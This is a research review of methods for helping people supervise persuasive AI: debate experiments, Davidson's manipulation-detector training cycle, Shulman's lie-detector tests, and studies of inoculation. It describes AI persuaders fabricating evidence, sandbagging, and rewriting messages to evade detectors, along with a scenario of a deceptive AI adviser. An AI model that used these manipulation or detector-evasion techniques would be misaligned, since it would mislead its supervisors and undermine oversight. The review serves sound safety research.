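In the experiments with hidden stories and COVID-19 claims, the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In Carro and colleagues (2026), the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued over statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". The experiments had 507 human participants. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

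The improvement with debate is less impressive because that group started below chance and had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group's. Based on the percentages, the groups appear to have had about 90 and 80 people, so this difference could easily be random variation.

Pooling several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. When the researchers combined votes after a debate and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

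Human time is expensive, so developers would like AI judges to decide most debates. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but it fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (a drop that could be due to chance) and from 72.3% to 47.5% for Google's small Gemma-3-4B. The stronger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debates.

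| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues* | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues* | AI models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

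*The "before" figures come from judges who had no adviser.

Debate helped most where the judges couldn't read the text themselves but could trust the quotations from it. Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily correct their errors. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, a copy in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). In panels of different models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a wrong answer.

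### Debaters with mistaken beliefs

Debate can favour the truth only if the debaters know it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models argued before an AI judge about moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. The researchers first asked each model for its opinion several times and kept only the questions it answered consistently. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinion, in both debate and consultancy. Yet when another model compared each debater's arguments for and against its own opinion, it rated the arguments against that opinion higher, particularly for clarity and relevance.

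The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether debate made verdicts more accurate. It does suggest that part of a debater's advantage comes from arguing for what the model believes. If both debaters are copies of a model with a mistaken belief, that advantage could help the wrong answer win.

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie, which Irving and colleagues counted as a strength. But when Carro and colleagues (2025) let models choose a side, the models tended to pick the one that suited the judge's described character over the one that matched their own opinion. Debate loses much of this strength if debaters choose their answers to please the judge.

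### Manipulation and speaking order

A symmetric technique no longer cancels out when only one debater uses it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with AI debates about detective stories, in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four techniques: anchoring (making an early piece of information dominate later judgement), logical fallacies, jargon or greater length. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

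The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. If the side arguing for the truth would otherwise win 60% of such debates, a shift of that size towards its opponent would leave it winning about 51%. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical attempts may work less well. The study was also too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

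Only 30% of participants could tell which side had used the technique. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48% against 63%), which suggests that a detector might help a judge. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. But better judges may pay more attention to such evidence, so telling everyone to do so might not help.

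If both sides used symmetric techniques equally well, the effects on the judge's view might cancel out, but the judge would still have less attention left for the evidence. Training debaters to win could also encourage manipulation, as training on human ratings can. Carro and colleagues (2026) cite two recent training experiments with different results. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate made a model less likely to exploit flaws in its reward than standard training on AI feedback did.

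Speaking order may also matter. In the detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the two stories in which the right side spoke first may just have been easier. By contrast, Carro and colleagues (2025) found that an AI judge tended to favour the second speaker when debaters took turns. Experimenters can largely avoid the problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing their arguments in both orders.

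### Judges who cannot follow the subject

A debate can narrow to a single point that the judge still can't assess. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters may reduce it to one logical step, which the judge can sometimes check without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers admit this is an uneasy solution, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. A judge might also understand every exchange in a long debate but lose track of the overall argument.

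In fields without an agreed test, such as philosophy, a debate may end in a disagreement about how much weight a consideration deserves, and the judge's prior opinion then matters a great deal. Irving and colleagues suggest that majority votes might reduce this bias and that people might become better judges with practice. The pooled verdicts in the 2026 experiment give some support to voting, but voting would not remove a bias that the judges share. In a discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving gave the example of people judging AI-written safety research who "love to be optimistic" that a new safety scheme will work.

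Debate also needs an opponent strong enough to notice the error. In the same discussion, Irving said that a debater should be unable to hide things from a similar model that can see its reasoning or context, but that this would not hold if one debater was much stronger than the other or the two were very different models. A weaker model might then lose to a false argument even if the judge understood the subject perfectly.

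## How could AI find manipulation techniques before they are used on supervisors?

Debate protects a judge less when both debaters are skilled manipulators, and most judges in the detective-story experiment couldn't tell which side was using a manipulative technique. Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* proposes preparing people in advance. A developer would train an AI system to manipulate people under controlled conditions, study how it succeeds, and train other systems to recognise its techniques. Davidson compares finding and addressing these flaws in people to finding and patching flaws in software.

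### The procedure

The version Davidson thinks most useful is a cycle:

1. A persuader argues for claims that the developer already knows to be true or false. It earns a reward when a person accepts the claim, and it may manipulate them to get it.
2. A second AI system, the analyser, studies the conversations and describes the techniques that the persuader used.
3. A detector learns to point out those techniques. AI systems write many examples of each one for it to learn from, and people check a random sample of the examples.
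4. The persuader trains again, this time on people who have the detector's help. Techniques that the detector flags should now work less well, so the persuader has to look for others.
5. The analyser and the detector learn the new techniques, and the cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding any.

The persuader never leaves the test environment. The developer releases the detector with a version of the same model that has not been trained to manipulate. The detector should be prepared for manipulation by the released model, because it has already been exposed to a model of the same generation that was trained to manipulate. It would miss a technique only if the released model came up with one that the persuader had not. The developer repeats the process for each new generation.

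In one variant, Davidson has the persuader learn after every conversation and the detector after every 100. He also describes a way to start without a persuader. People list 500 truths and 500 falsehoods that are controversial or not obvious, and collect ten arguments for each. An AI system then looks for features that are more common in the 5,000 arguments for falsehoods than in the 5,000 for truths. This would cover techniques that people already use online, while the cycle is meant to find new ones.

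The analyser is rewarded when people find its descriptions sensible and well supported. Davidson thinks this is probably safer than rewarding it for results. But this reward also makes the analyser a persuader of sorts, since a plausible account of a technique that doesn't exist could be rewarded as much as a correct one. He suggests an additional reward for techniques that prove common and effective, which would require an experiment in which some persuaders use the technique and others don't.

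### Why people must be able to understand the techniques

Davidson asks the analyser to define each technique clearly enough that a person, given time and some help from narrow AI systems, could tell whether a piece of text contains it. Some definitions would be as simple as "appeals to emotion". Others might describe an argument that uses the word "important" in two slightly different senses, so that the conclusion doesn't follow. Few people would notice the change in meaning unaided, but a careful reader can confirm it once a detector points to the two sentences that use the word.

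This requirement lets people check the detector. They can examine a random sample of its flags to see whether the technique is really there, and a sample of unflagged text to see what it missed. The requirement also helps when people use the detector on a new subject, because a person who understands why the two senses of "important" break an argument about vaccines can recognise the same fault in an argument about software.

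A detector that relied on patterns no human could understand might catch more manipulation. Davidson sees a significant drawback, though, because nobody could tell whether such a detector was still working properly in a new setting. If it approved an AI-written safety plan, the supervisor would have to trust the detector instead of the plan's author.

A detector may need to be nearly as advanced as the system it monitors to find the subtlest manipulation techniques, and it might then collude with that system by not reporting them. Davidson proposes using several detectors, some very limited and some more advanced. A limited detector that recognises only one technique and has no memory or long-term plans has little opportunity to collude.

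### What a flag is worth

A detector could show a supervisor how strongly a technique is associated with false claims. Davidson's example is a message that an AI is three times as likely to use a certain argument structure when it is lying. How much this should alarm the supervisor depends on how often the AI argues for false claims.

Suppose the technique appears in 30% of arguments for false claims and 10% of arguments for true ones. A flag then triples the odds that the claim is false. If half of the claims are false, as in the persuader's training, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a 75% chance that the flagged claim is false. If only 1% are false, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a chance of about 3%.

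| Share of claims that are false | Chance that a flagged claim is false | Chance that an unflagged claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 44% |
| 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

If 1% of claims are false, a supervisor who receives 10,000 arguments will see 1,020 flags, 30 on false claims and 990 on true ones. Another 70 false claims will have no flag. A supervisor who investigates every flag will probably give up long before finding all 30. For a single flag to raise the chance that a claim is false from 1% to 50%, the technique would have to be 99 times as common in arguments for false claims as in arguments for true ones.

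Several flags are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Three independent flags of this strength would raise a 1% chance to 21%. If the detector has found one technique and given it three names, the chance rises only to 3%, the same as with one flag.

The factor of three would be uncertain. After 100 conversations, half of them about false claims, the detector might have recorded the technique 15 times in arguments for false claims and five times in arguments for true ones. Those counts are compatible with a true factor from about 1.2 to 7.6.

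A flag for a symmetric technique may also give no evidence about whether a claim is true. Symmetry concerns how well a technique works, while the factor by which a flag changes the odds depends on how often persuaders use the technique for false claims compared with true ones. If a persuader always flatters, a flag for flattery doesn't change the odds. Davidson partly merges the two ideas in a footnote that defines symmetric features as those that occur at least as often when the conclusion is false. Persuaders may flatter more often for false claims, because a persuader with good evidence has less need to. Even a flag that leaves the odds unchanged could help if it leads a supervisor to reconsider how much of their confidence came from the flattery. Experiments would have to test whether people use warnings this way.

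### Checking a random sample

Supervisors can also investigate a few cases thoroughly. Davidson suggests taking 100 random cases in which one AI accuses another of manipulation, spending whatever effort it takes to establish who was right, and rewarding the AIs accordingly. He writes that this will probably catch manipulation that occurs more than 1% of the time.

If manipulation occurs in a share p of the cases, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one example is

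1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If a developer checks 100 cases, the chance of catching at least one manipulation is 63% when p = 1% and about 10% when p = 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the developer would need to check about 300 cases at the 1% rate and 3,000 at the 0.1% rate. These figures assume that a thorough investigation always finds the manipulation. If it finds only half, the chance with 100 cases at the 1% rate falls to 39%.

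Sampling therefore catches habitual manipulation more reliably than rare, well-chosen acts. A chatbot that exaggerates in one answer out of 20 will almost certainly be caught, and training can then discourage it. Davidson acknowledges that a system could do great harm by tricking people on 1,000 tasks out of a million. At that rate, 0.1%, a sample of 100 tasks would probably include none of them. Sampling more of the tasks where a mistake would be disastrous would help, if the developer can identify them in advance.

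### Where the cycle might end

In an appendix, Davidson argues that the cycle would also lead persuaders to prefer asymmetric techniques. If a persuader sometimes uses a technique that works much better for true claims, the detector will learn to treat it as a sign of truth. The persuader then has a reason to use it whenever the claim is true, and to avoid symmetric techniques because they become a warning sign. With a false claim, it can only imitate an asymmetric technique, for example with a fake proof.

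This is close to the unravelling in Milgrom's market, with checkable arguments in place of certificates. It depends on a similar assumption, that the persuader cares only about the current conversation.

Suppose a persuader argues for 100 claims, half of them true. If it never gives a checkable argument, people accept 60 of the claims, whether true or false, at the same 60% rate. If it gives one for every true claim, people accept those 50 and learn to reject the rest. A persuader trying to maximize its total would therefore withhold checkable arguments. But a persuader trying only to win the current conversation would use one whenever the claim is true, because it raises the chance of acceptance from 60% to 100%.

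Davidson relies on training that rewards each conversation separately, and he assumes that this training produces a system that pursues that reward. A persuader with longer-term aims could behave differently, and he is most concerned about such systems.

The other assumption is that the detector can tell real asymmetric techniques from imitations. Suppose a persuader gives a sound, checkable argument for 80% of true claims, and the detector accepts an imitation for 10% of false ones. The detector's approval then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by eight. If imitations improve until they pass 60% of the time, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and supervisors who still rely on the detector will be worse off than if they had none. Davidson calls this stage a race and doesn't claim that the detector must win. In a similar race, OpenAI's prover-verifier game, the verifier became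 harder to fool but people apparently didn't.

If the persuader stopped finding new techniques, the reason would also be unclear. The persuader might have run out of techniques that work on people, or only out of those it could find through its training.

### Has anyone tried it?

Researchers have tried parts of this cycle, but nobody appears to have published a full run with human listeners. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) covers the first step. Models argued in 1,221 games, each with a fixed set of evidence, and earned rewards based on how far they had moved the listener's belief after three rounds. Training greatly increased their use of false information, misrepresentation and pressure to believe. The researchers then looked for ways to reduce these tactics.

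The increase was larger when the listener was harder to persuade. Although a detector is also meant to make people harder to persuade, this result doesn't test Davidson's argument, which needs a listener who penalises invented evidence in particular. A listener who is hard to persuade may doubt true and false evidence equally, in which case inventing stronger evidence may be the persuader's best option. The experiment would have to add a detector to test Davidson's argument.

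Other work covers the later steps. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a third-party model that oversees conversations to protect people from hostile persuasion. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 try to hide backdoors in code it wrote, and tested ways to get useful code from it without letting the backdoors through. Davidson's collaborator Carl Shulman told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the researchers made progress but didn't fully succeed.

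### Could the research arm manipulators?

Davidson calls the proposal "gain of function" research, a term that usually refers to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In a comment on the published post, Roger Dearnaley warned that if the research found techniques that work reliably on almost everyone, criminals, advertisers and autocrats would want them. Dearnaley asked how anyone could train the public to resist a technique without revealing it, and suggested that it might be best to record how hard the techniques were to find and then destroy the results.

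Davidson lists leaks among the risks. His design reduces this risk somewhat, because only the detectors and the people who check them need access to the techniques, and the released models don't learn them. Researchers could publish how many people a persuader fooled without publishing its conversations. But the detector can also leak information, because anyone who can query it freely can rewrite a message until it isn't flagged, and may end up with a technique the detector misses. In reply to a similar worry about AI systems, Davidson says a persuader that has to avoid every known technique may be left with less effective ones.

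Dearnaley also gave a reason to think the danger from human misuse is limited. If evolution made people hard to manipulate, as Barnes argued, any technique that works on almost everyone may require superhuman ability to carry out. A criminal who stole a description of it couldn't use it without a very capable AI system. This protection will weaken if such systems become widely available.

Another commenter, David Johnston, asked whether the research would create techniques that would not otherwise exist. This seems the right test. A developer learns little that is dangerous by confirming that flattery works, but more by training its best model for months to find new techniques. It would make sense to build the detectors and decide who may see the results before starting that training. Human participants also need protection, since the experiment is designed to leave some of them believing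 falsehoods. In the conspiracy experiments, correcting participants promptly largely undid the damage.

### Could a persuader hold back?

A persuader that realises its successes will be used to train detectors might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Davidson considers this especially risky with superhuman systems. The developer would see a low success rate and conclude that people were hard to manipulate.

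In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman thinks systematic sandbagging is "relatively unlikely" while training directly rewards success, though he would test for it. He explains that training keeps making small changes to a model and strengthens whatever earns more reward. A persuader that usually holds back will sometimes succeed by accident, and training will make those successes more frequent.

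This works less well for techniques the persuader never tries, because training can't reinforce them. A developer could catch crude sandbagging by comparing the persuader with ordinary models that have only been prompted to be persuasive. If months of training produced a persuader less convincing than GPT-4o with a good prompt, something would be wrong. But a persuader that used every familiar technique and held back a new one would pass this test. Davidson's partial solution is to reward the analysers for variety and have people and other AI systems propose techniques independently.

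### Techniques that depend on context

A persuader that practises on crowd workers with questions about history may never discover what would work on an engineer reviewing code. Techniques also change within a conversation. *CogManip* (2026) found that models tended to use obfuscation and sycophancy in the early turns, fabrication and false claims of authority in the middle, and emotional pressure near the end. The techniques that the study rated most harmful were concentrated in the middle, so a detector trained on opening messages would see few examples of them.

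Davidson proposes making the tests resemble real work. The persuader would argue for claims about, for example, why a piece of code has a certain structure or whether a safety proposal is sound, and its listeners would be the people who supervise AI systems. Ideally they would meet these claims during their normal work, without knowing that deception was more likely than usual. The tests would also keep them alert, since people who find that an AI is nearly always right may stop checking. To get test claims with known answers, the developer could investigate real disputes between AI systems and keep the ones it settles.

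That last step favours disputes that somebody can settle, so the detector would learn least about the questions where supervisors most need help. Davidson accepts that some deceptions will be specific to a subject and that nobody will have seen them before, such as a flaw in code written in a new programming language.

### Omission and misleading truths

Davidson would use statistics to catch an AI system that never praises a certain group. A tester describes a dispute between two communities, asks the AI which is in the wrong, and then repeats the question with different communities in the same roles. If the AI is consistently harsher towards one community across hundreds of questions, it is probably biased, even if every answer looks reasonable.

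An idea from Shulman's interview with 80,000 Hours could extend this to paltering. Researchers can measure the false beliefs that an accurate news article creates by asking readers questions with known answers. In the warehouse example, they would ask how often the owner had raised the insurance in earlier years. If 40% of people wrongly believe that the increase was unusual before they read the article, and 75% believe it afterwards, the article has misled readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. An AI system trained to predict such changes could then check articles in bulk.

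This method doesn't need a list of techniques because it measures false beliefs directly. But someone has to think of the right questions, which was also hard for the listener. The method works best on subjects where researchers already know which facts people tend to get wrong.

### Slow experiments and fast models

Davidson worries that experiments with people would take too long for a cautious company that has a three-month lead over its competitors and wants to use it for safety work. Detecting a truth advantage of 5 points requires about 2,200 judgements. Crowd workers could provide those in a few days. If the company instead asked 20 of its own supervisors for three judgements a day each, one round would take 37 working days, and the lead would be gone before the second round finished. Davidson recommends setting up the process early and building it into the company's normal work.

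Testing techniques on simulated people would be faster than testing them on real ones. Cheng and You trained a small Llama model to persuade another Llama model, and it also became better at persuading models from two other families, Mistral and Qwen, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. This doesn't show that the skill would carry over to people, and a technique that works only on people would never appear in such a simulation.

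Simulated people could also help a company manipulate its users. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* argues that simulations would add little, because such a company can already experiment on its real users. Outside evaluators have no users to experiment on, so they gain more from simulations, which also let them compare different models under the same conditions.

Davidson guesses that a fast version of the cycle might let people supervise systems trained with 100 times more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than they otherwise could. He doubts that it would work for an AI with "IQ 400", whose techniques people might not understand even after an explanation. He still considers the gain worthwhile, because the systems that people could supervise might help find a better method. If a persuader kept succeeding in ways that no analyser could explain,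 the developer would at least learn that supervision was failing.

### Shulman's version

In the interview with Patel, Shulman proposed a related method, in which researchers train AI systems to deceive people while monitoring them with lie detectors that read the systems' internal activity. The researchers would reward a model for saying that the sky is green without setting off the detector, and if it eventually succeeded, they would know that the detector can't be trusted. He emphasised that people can see whether such an attack has worked even when they don't understand how. For example, if an AI's task is to break into an isolated computer and display a blue banana, people only need to check whether the banana appears.

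Patel objected that if you gave someone an electric shock whenever a polygraph indicated a lie, they would just become a better liar. Shulman replied that polygraphs measure outward signs that people can learn to control, and that the purpose of the exercise is to find out whether training defeats a detector. That answers the objection for testing, but the objection is stronger against using the same detector to set rewards, which Davidson also proposes, because a model could learn to avoid being flagged while continuing to mislead.

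A year later, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that researchers should look for rules of good reasoning that hold up against a determined liar. For example, scientists can register their hypotheses before they collect data. He said that only about half of the results in prestigious journals replicate, whereas studies that journals accept based on a registered plan replicate about as often as their statistics imply. An AI system would have to follow such rules and answer cross-examination by a weaker model. Researchers would train it to lie within the rules, and would keep improving the rules until lying failed and telling the truth still worked.

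This reverses Davidson's approach, in which a detector has to recognise each bad technique and misses new ones until the next round of training. A rule applies to every argument, including those that use techniques nobody has thought of. But it also excludes some true claims, since plenty of sound advice rests on experience that no one registered in advance. Shulman wants the set of rules to be small and simple, so that nobody can tailor it to produce the answers they prefer.

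He hopes to extend rules that succeed on questions with known answers to philosophy and other subjects without them. Wei Dai, who often writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, doubts that this kind of transfer is enough. He commented on Davidson's post that some deceptions may work only in philosophy, where there are no known answers to train on. Lukas Finnveden replied that people have always relied on such transfer, since evolution selected human minds for practical success and they turned out to be much better at philosophy than those of our chimpanzee-like ancestors. Dai thought it plausible both that the approach would help and that philosophical reasoning involves something that practice on factual questions can't capture. An experiment could narrow this disagreement a little by checking whether rules developed in one factual subject work in a very different one, but it wouldn't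 test the step Dai doubts, from factual subjects to philosophy.

### Trusting a competent adviser

All of these methods look for something wrong with an argument. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that a very capable AI adviser will be right again and again and that it will be in people's interest to believe it, so people who picture a pushy salesman are looking for the wrong thing.

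In the post's main example, a politician once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely reports that a trusted human adviser is secretly working against the politician. Staff, a think tank and letters from voters all seem to confirm it, but their information comes from the same AI. The AI's manner is no different from usual, and the politician believes the lie for the same reason they believed hundreds of true and useful reports.

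A commenter replied that human experts also mislead politicians, for example by exaggerating threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived it. The commenter agreed that people would feel a strong "temptation to defer" to systems far more capable than they are, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. The distinction matters for defence because a detector can flag a technique such as flattery, but a supervisor may defer to an AI because of its good track record, which isn't a technique. A supervisor who ignored that record would make worse decisions most of the time.

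Some evidence suggests that bad advice can pass as helpful. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% would have chosen that option anyway, a fivefold increase in the odds would raise the share to 56%, and an eightfold increase would raise it to 67%.

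Flags help least when the adviser is nearly always honest. If it misleads a supervisor once in 1,000 decisions, a flag that triples the odds raises the chance of deception from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the supervisor could reasonably ignore it. Whether to check the advice then depends more on the stakes than on the flag. Suppose an independent check costs $2,000 and always reveals a deception. Without a flag, the check is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than $2 million. A flag lowers that threshold to about $670,000, so it changes what the supervisor should do only when a mistake would cost between those two amounts. If a mistake would cost less, it makes sense to trust the adviser despite a flag, and if it would cost more, to check even without one.

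## Can people be trained to resist false claims without rejecting true ones?

A detector helps a supervisor only while it is running, and only with techniques it has learned. Training could give people some protection that doesn't depend on a detector. Much of the dispute about training is over whether it helps people tell true claims from false ones or only makes them more sceptical of both.

When most claims are true, a general increase in doubt mainly causes people to reject more true claims. Suppose a course makes a supervisor 5 percentage points less likely to accept each claim, whether true or false. If the supervisor then reviews 1,000 claims, of which 10 are false, they will reject on average about 50 more true claims and 0.5 more false ones.

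### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, and he thought weakened arguments against a belief, together with their refutation, might prepare people for stronger attacks later. He tested this on beliefs that nearly everyone held and had never needed to defend, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. According to the summary in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), people who had seen counterarguments refuted resisted later attacks better than people who had read only supporting arguments.

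McGuire measured how well people held on to a belief, not whether they were right to hold it. Another of his test beliefs was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to catch tuberculosis early. Doctors no longer recommend this for the general public, so successful inoculation would have helped people resist what is now standard advice.

Banas and Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation theory in a 2010 meta-analysis and found that inoculation makes people more resistant to persuasion. The resistance extended to arguments the treatment hadn't covered, though it weakened after about two weeks. Inoculation usually begins with a warning that someone will try to change the person's mind, but *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) notes that a more threatening warning doesn't necessarily produce more resistance.

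Newer versions of inoculation teach people to recognise techniques rather than to defend a particular belief. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five 90-second videos about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warns viewers about the technique, explains it and gives a harmless example. In six trials with about 6,500 people, viewers rated invented social media posts that either used the technique or were neutral versions of the same post.

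The videos improved people's ability to recognise the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. Their ability to tell trustworthy from untrustworthy posts improved less, by 0.10 to 0.44, and the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers which technique a headline used. Viewers did slightly better than people who had not seen the advertisement. If about half of people answer such a question correctly, the difference is 4 or 5 percentage points, just below the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance they would consider meaningful.

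The manipulative posts in these trials were not necessarily false. One example was a YouTube headline that we must either improve the education system or deal with crime on the streets. This is a false choice, but a fact-checker couldn't look it up. Recognising a manipulative technique is a different skill from recognising a falsehood. A supervisor who learned to reject emotional language would reject a true warning written in alarm, and might accept a false reassurance if it were written calmly.

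People may also fail to use what they have learned unless somebody asks them to. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that most of the evidence comes from asking people directly about techniques. They tested inoculation against emotional manipulation in a feed, where people have to notice the manipulation for themselves, and found that it had little effect. A supervisor reading an AI system's report similarly has to notice persuasion techniques without being prompted.

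### Games that made players more sceptical

The best-known inoculation programme is *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. Players run a fake news empire and gain followers by impersonating others, stirring up emotion, dividing audiences, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), an early randomised trial, found that the game lowered players' ratings of the reliability of misleading headlines by 0.60 standard deviations.

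That figure doesn't show whether players also came to distrust accurate headlines. To find out, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19. Players in such studies usually rate each headline on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers treated each point as a possible threshold and calculated the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines rated at or above it.

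Plotting these pairs of shares gives a curve. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The area stays the same if a player rates every headline one point lower than before. The method also avoids the bell-curve assumption behind d'.

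When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true from false. In Basol and colleagues' trial, for example, players' ability to tell them apart improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, while their scepticism rose by 0.47. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that such a shift can do more harm than the credulity it replaces. Someone who rejects sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may be worse off than someone who believes that 5G masts cause the disease.

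Two studies of *Bad News* did show better discrimination. The original, with about 14,000 players, used true headlines so famous that players rated them near the top of the scale before the game, so any added scepticism was unlikely to show in the ratings. The other had 1,002 participants in India and found a gain of 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier.

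*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated the Indian study with 150 people and varied which set of headlines came first. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Each set contained only two true headlines and six false ones. The sample was too small to detect a slight improvement, but it should have been large enough to detect one the size the original study reported.

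The choice of headlines can also make a general rise in scepticism look like a better ability to tell true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of false posts that people initially believe and true posts that they already doubt. Greater scepticism would then lower the ratings of the false posts more, because ratings of the true ones have less room to fall. Training materials for supervisors could have the same flaw if their false claims were unusually plausible and their true ones unusually odd.

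### The case for inoculation

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical or credulous overall.

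The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford considers this evidence strong but not decisive. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so a flaw in their shared methods could affect them all. For instance, the false items might be easier to recognise as false than real misinformation is. He also cites an independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which misinformation training made people more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

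Other results are mixed. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people, covering polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. All three helped viewers detect manipulative posts without changing their opinion of other posts, but only the polarisation video clearly improved their ability to tell the two apart. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), one treatment slightly improved detection of false claims against climate action, but not of false claims in favour of it or of true claims of either kind.

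Inoculation probably makes people somewhat better at telling true items from false ones when the false items use the techniques they have just learned about and the true items don't. That would explain why results depend so much on the materials. Supervisors can't rely on that difference, because an AI system arguing for a false claim may write in the same style as one arguing for a true claim.

### Practice with corrected answers

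Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why *Bad News* might not make people better at telling true news from false. It teaches people about false news but little about how to recognise true news. Some of the signs it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. And it teaches explicit rules, although people judging headlines seem to rely largely on intuition. The researchers recommend showing trainees many true and false examples and telling them after each one whether they judged it correctly. In an experiment they cite, such practice markedly improved people's ability to distinguish real faces from AI-generated ones.

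Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added such practice to the game. In their first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new headlines. After each one, half of them learned whether the headline was real, whether their rating was right, and which technique, if any, the headline used. A week later, everyone again rated the headlines they had rated before the game, on which nobody had received feedback. People who had only played the game rated false headlines as slightly less reliable than before and real ones about the same. People who had received feedback rated false headlines as much less reliable and real ones as more reliable, an increase that scepticism alone couldn't produce.

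Part of the gain may come from the feedback praising only ratings near the ends of the scale, which could have taught people to give more extreme answers. The test also included just three real headlines. A second experiment with about 300 people, which included feedback that didn't reserve praise for extreme ratings, again found improvement on both kinds of headline. However, when the researchers built feedback into the public version of *Bad News*, discrimination improved by only 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider negligible.

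Decades of research on lie detection show a similar pattern. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 controlled studies and found that training improved overall accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. Trainees got better at identifying lies (by 0.42 standard deviations) but not truthful statements (0.06). When the training taught signs of truthfulness instead, only accuracy on truthful statements improved. This suggests that trainees partly learn to look for, and so report, whatever the course teaches them to detect. Training based on what speakers said worked better than training based on their body language or tone, which is encouraging for supervisors, who mostly deal with text.

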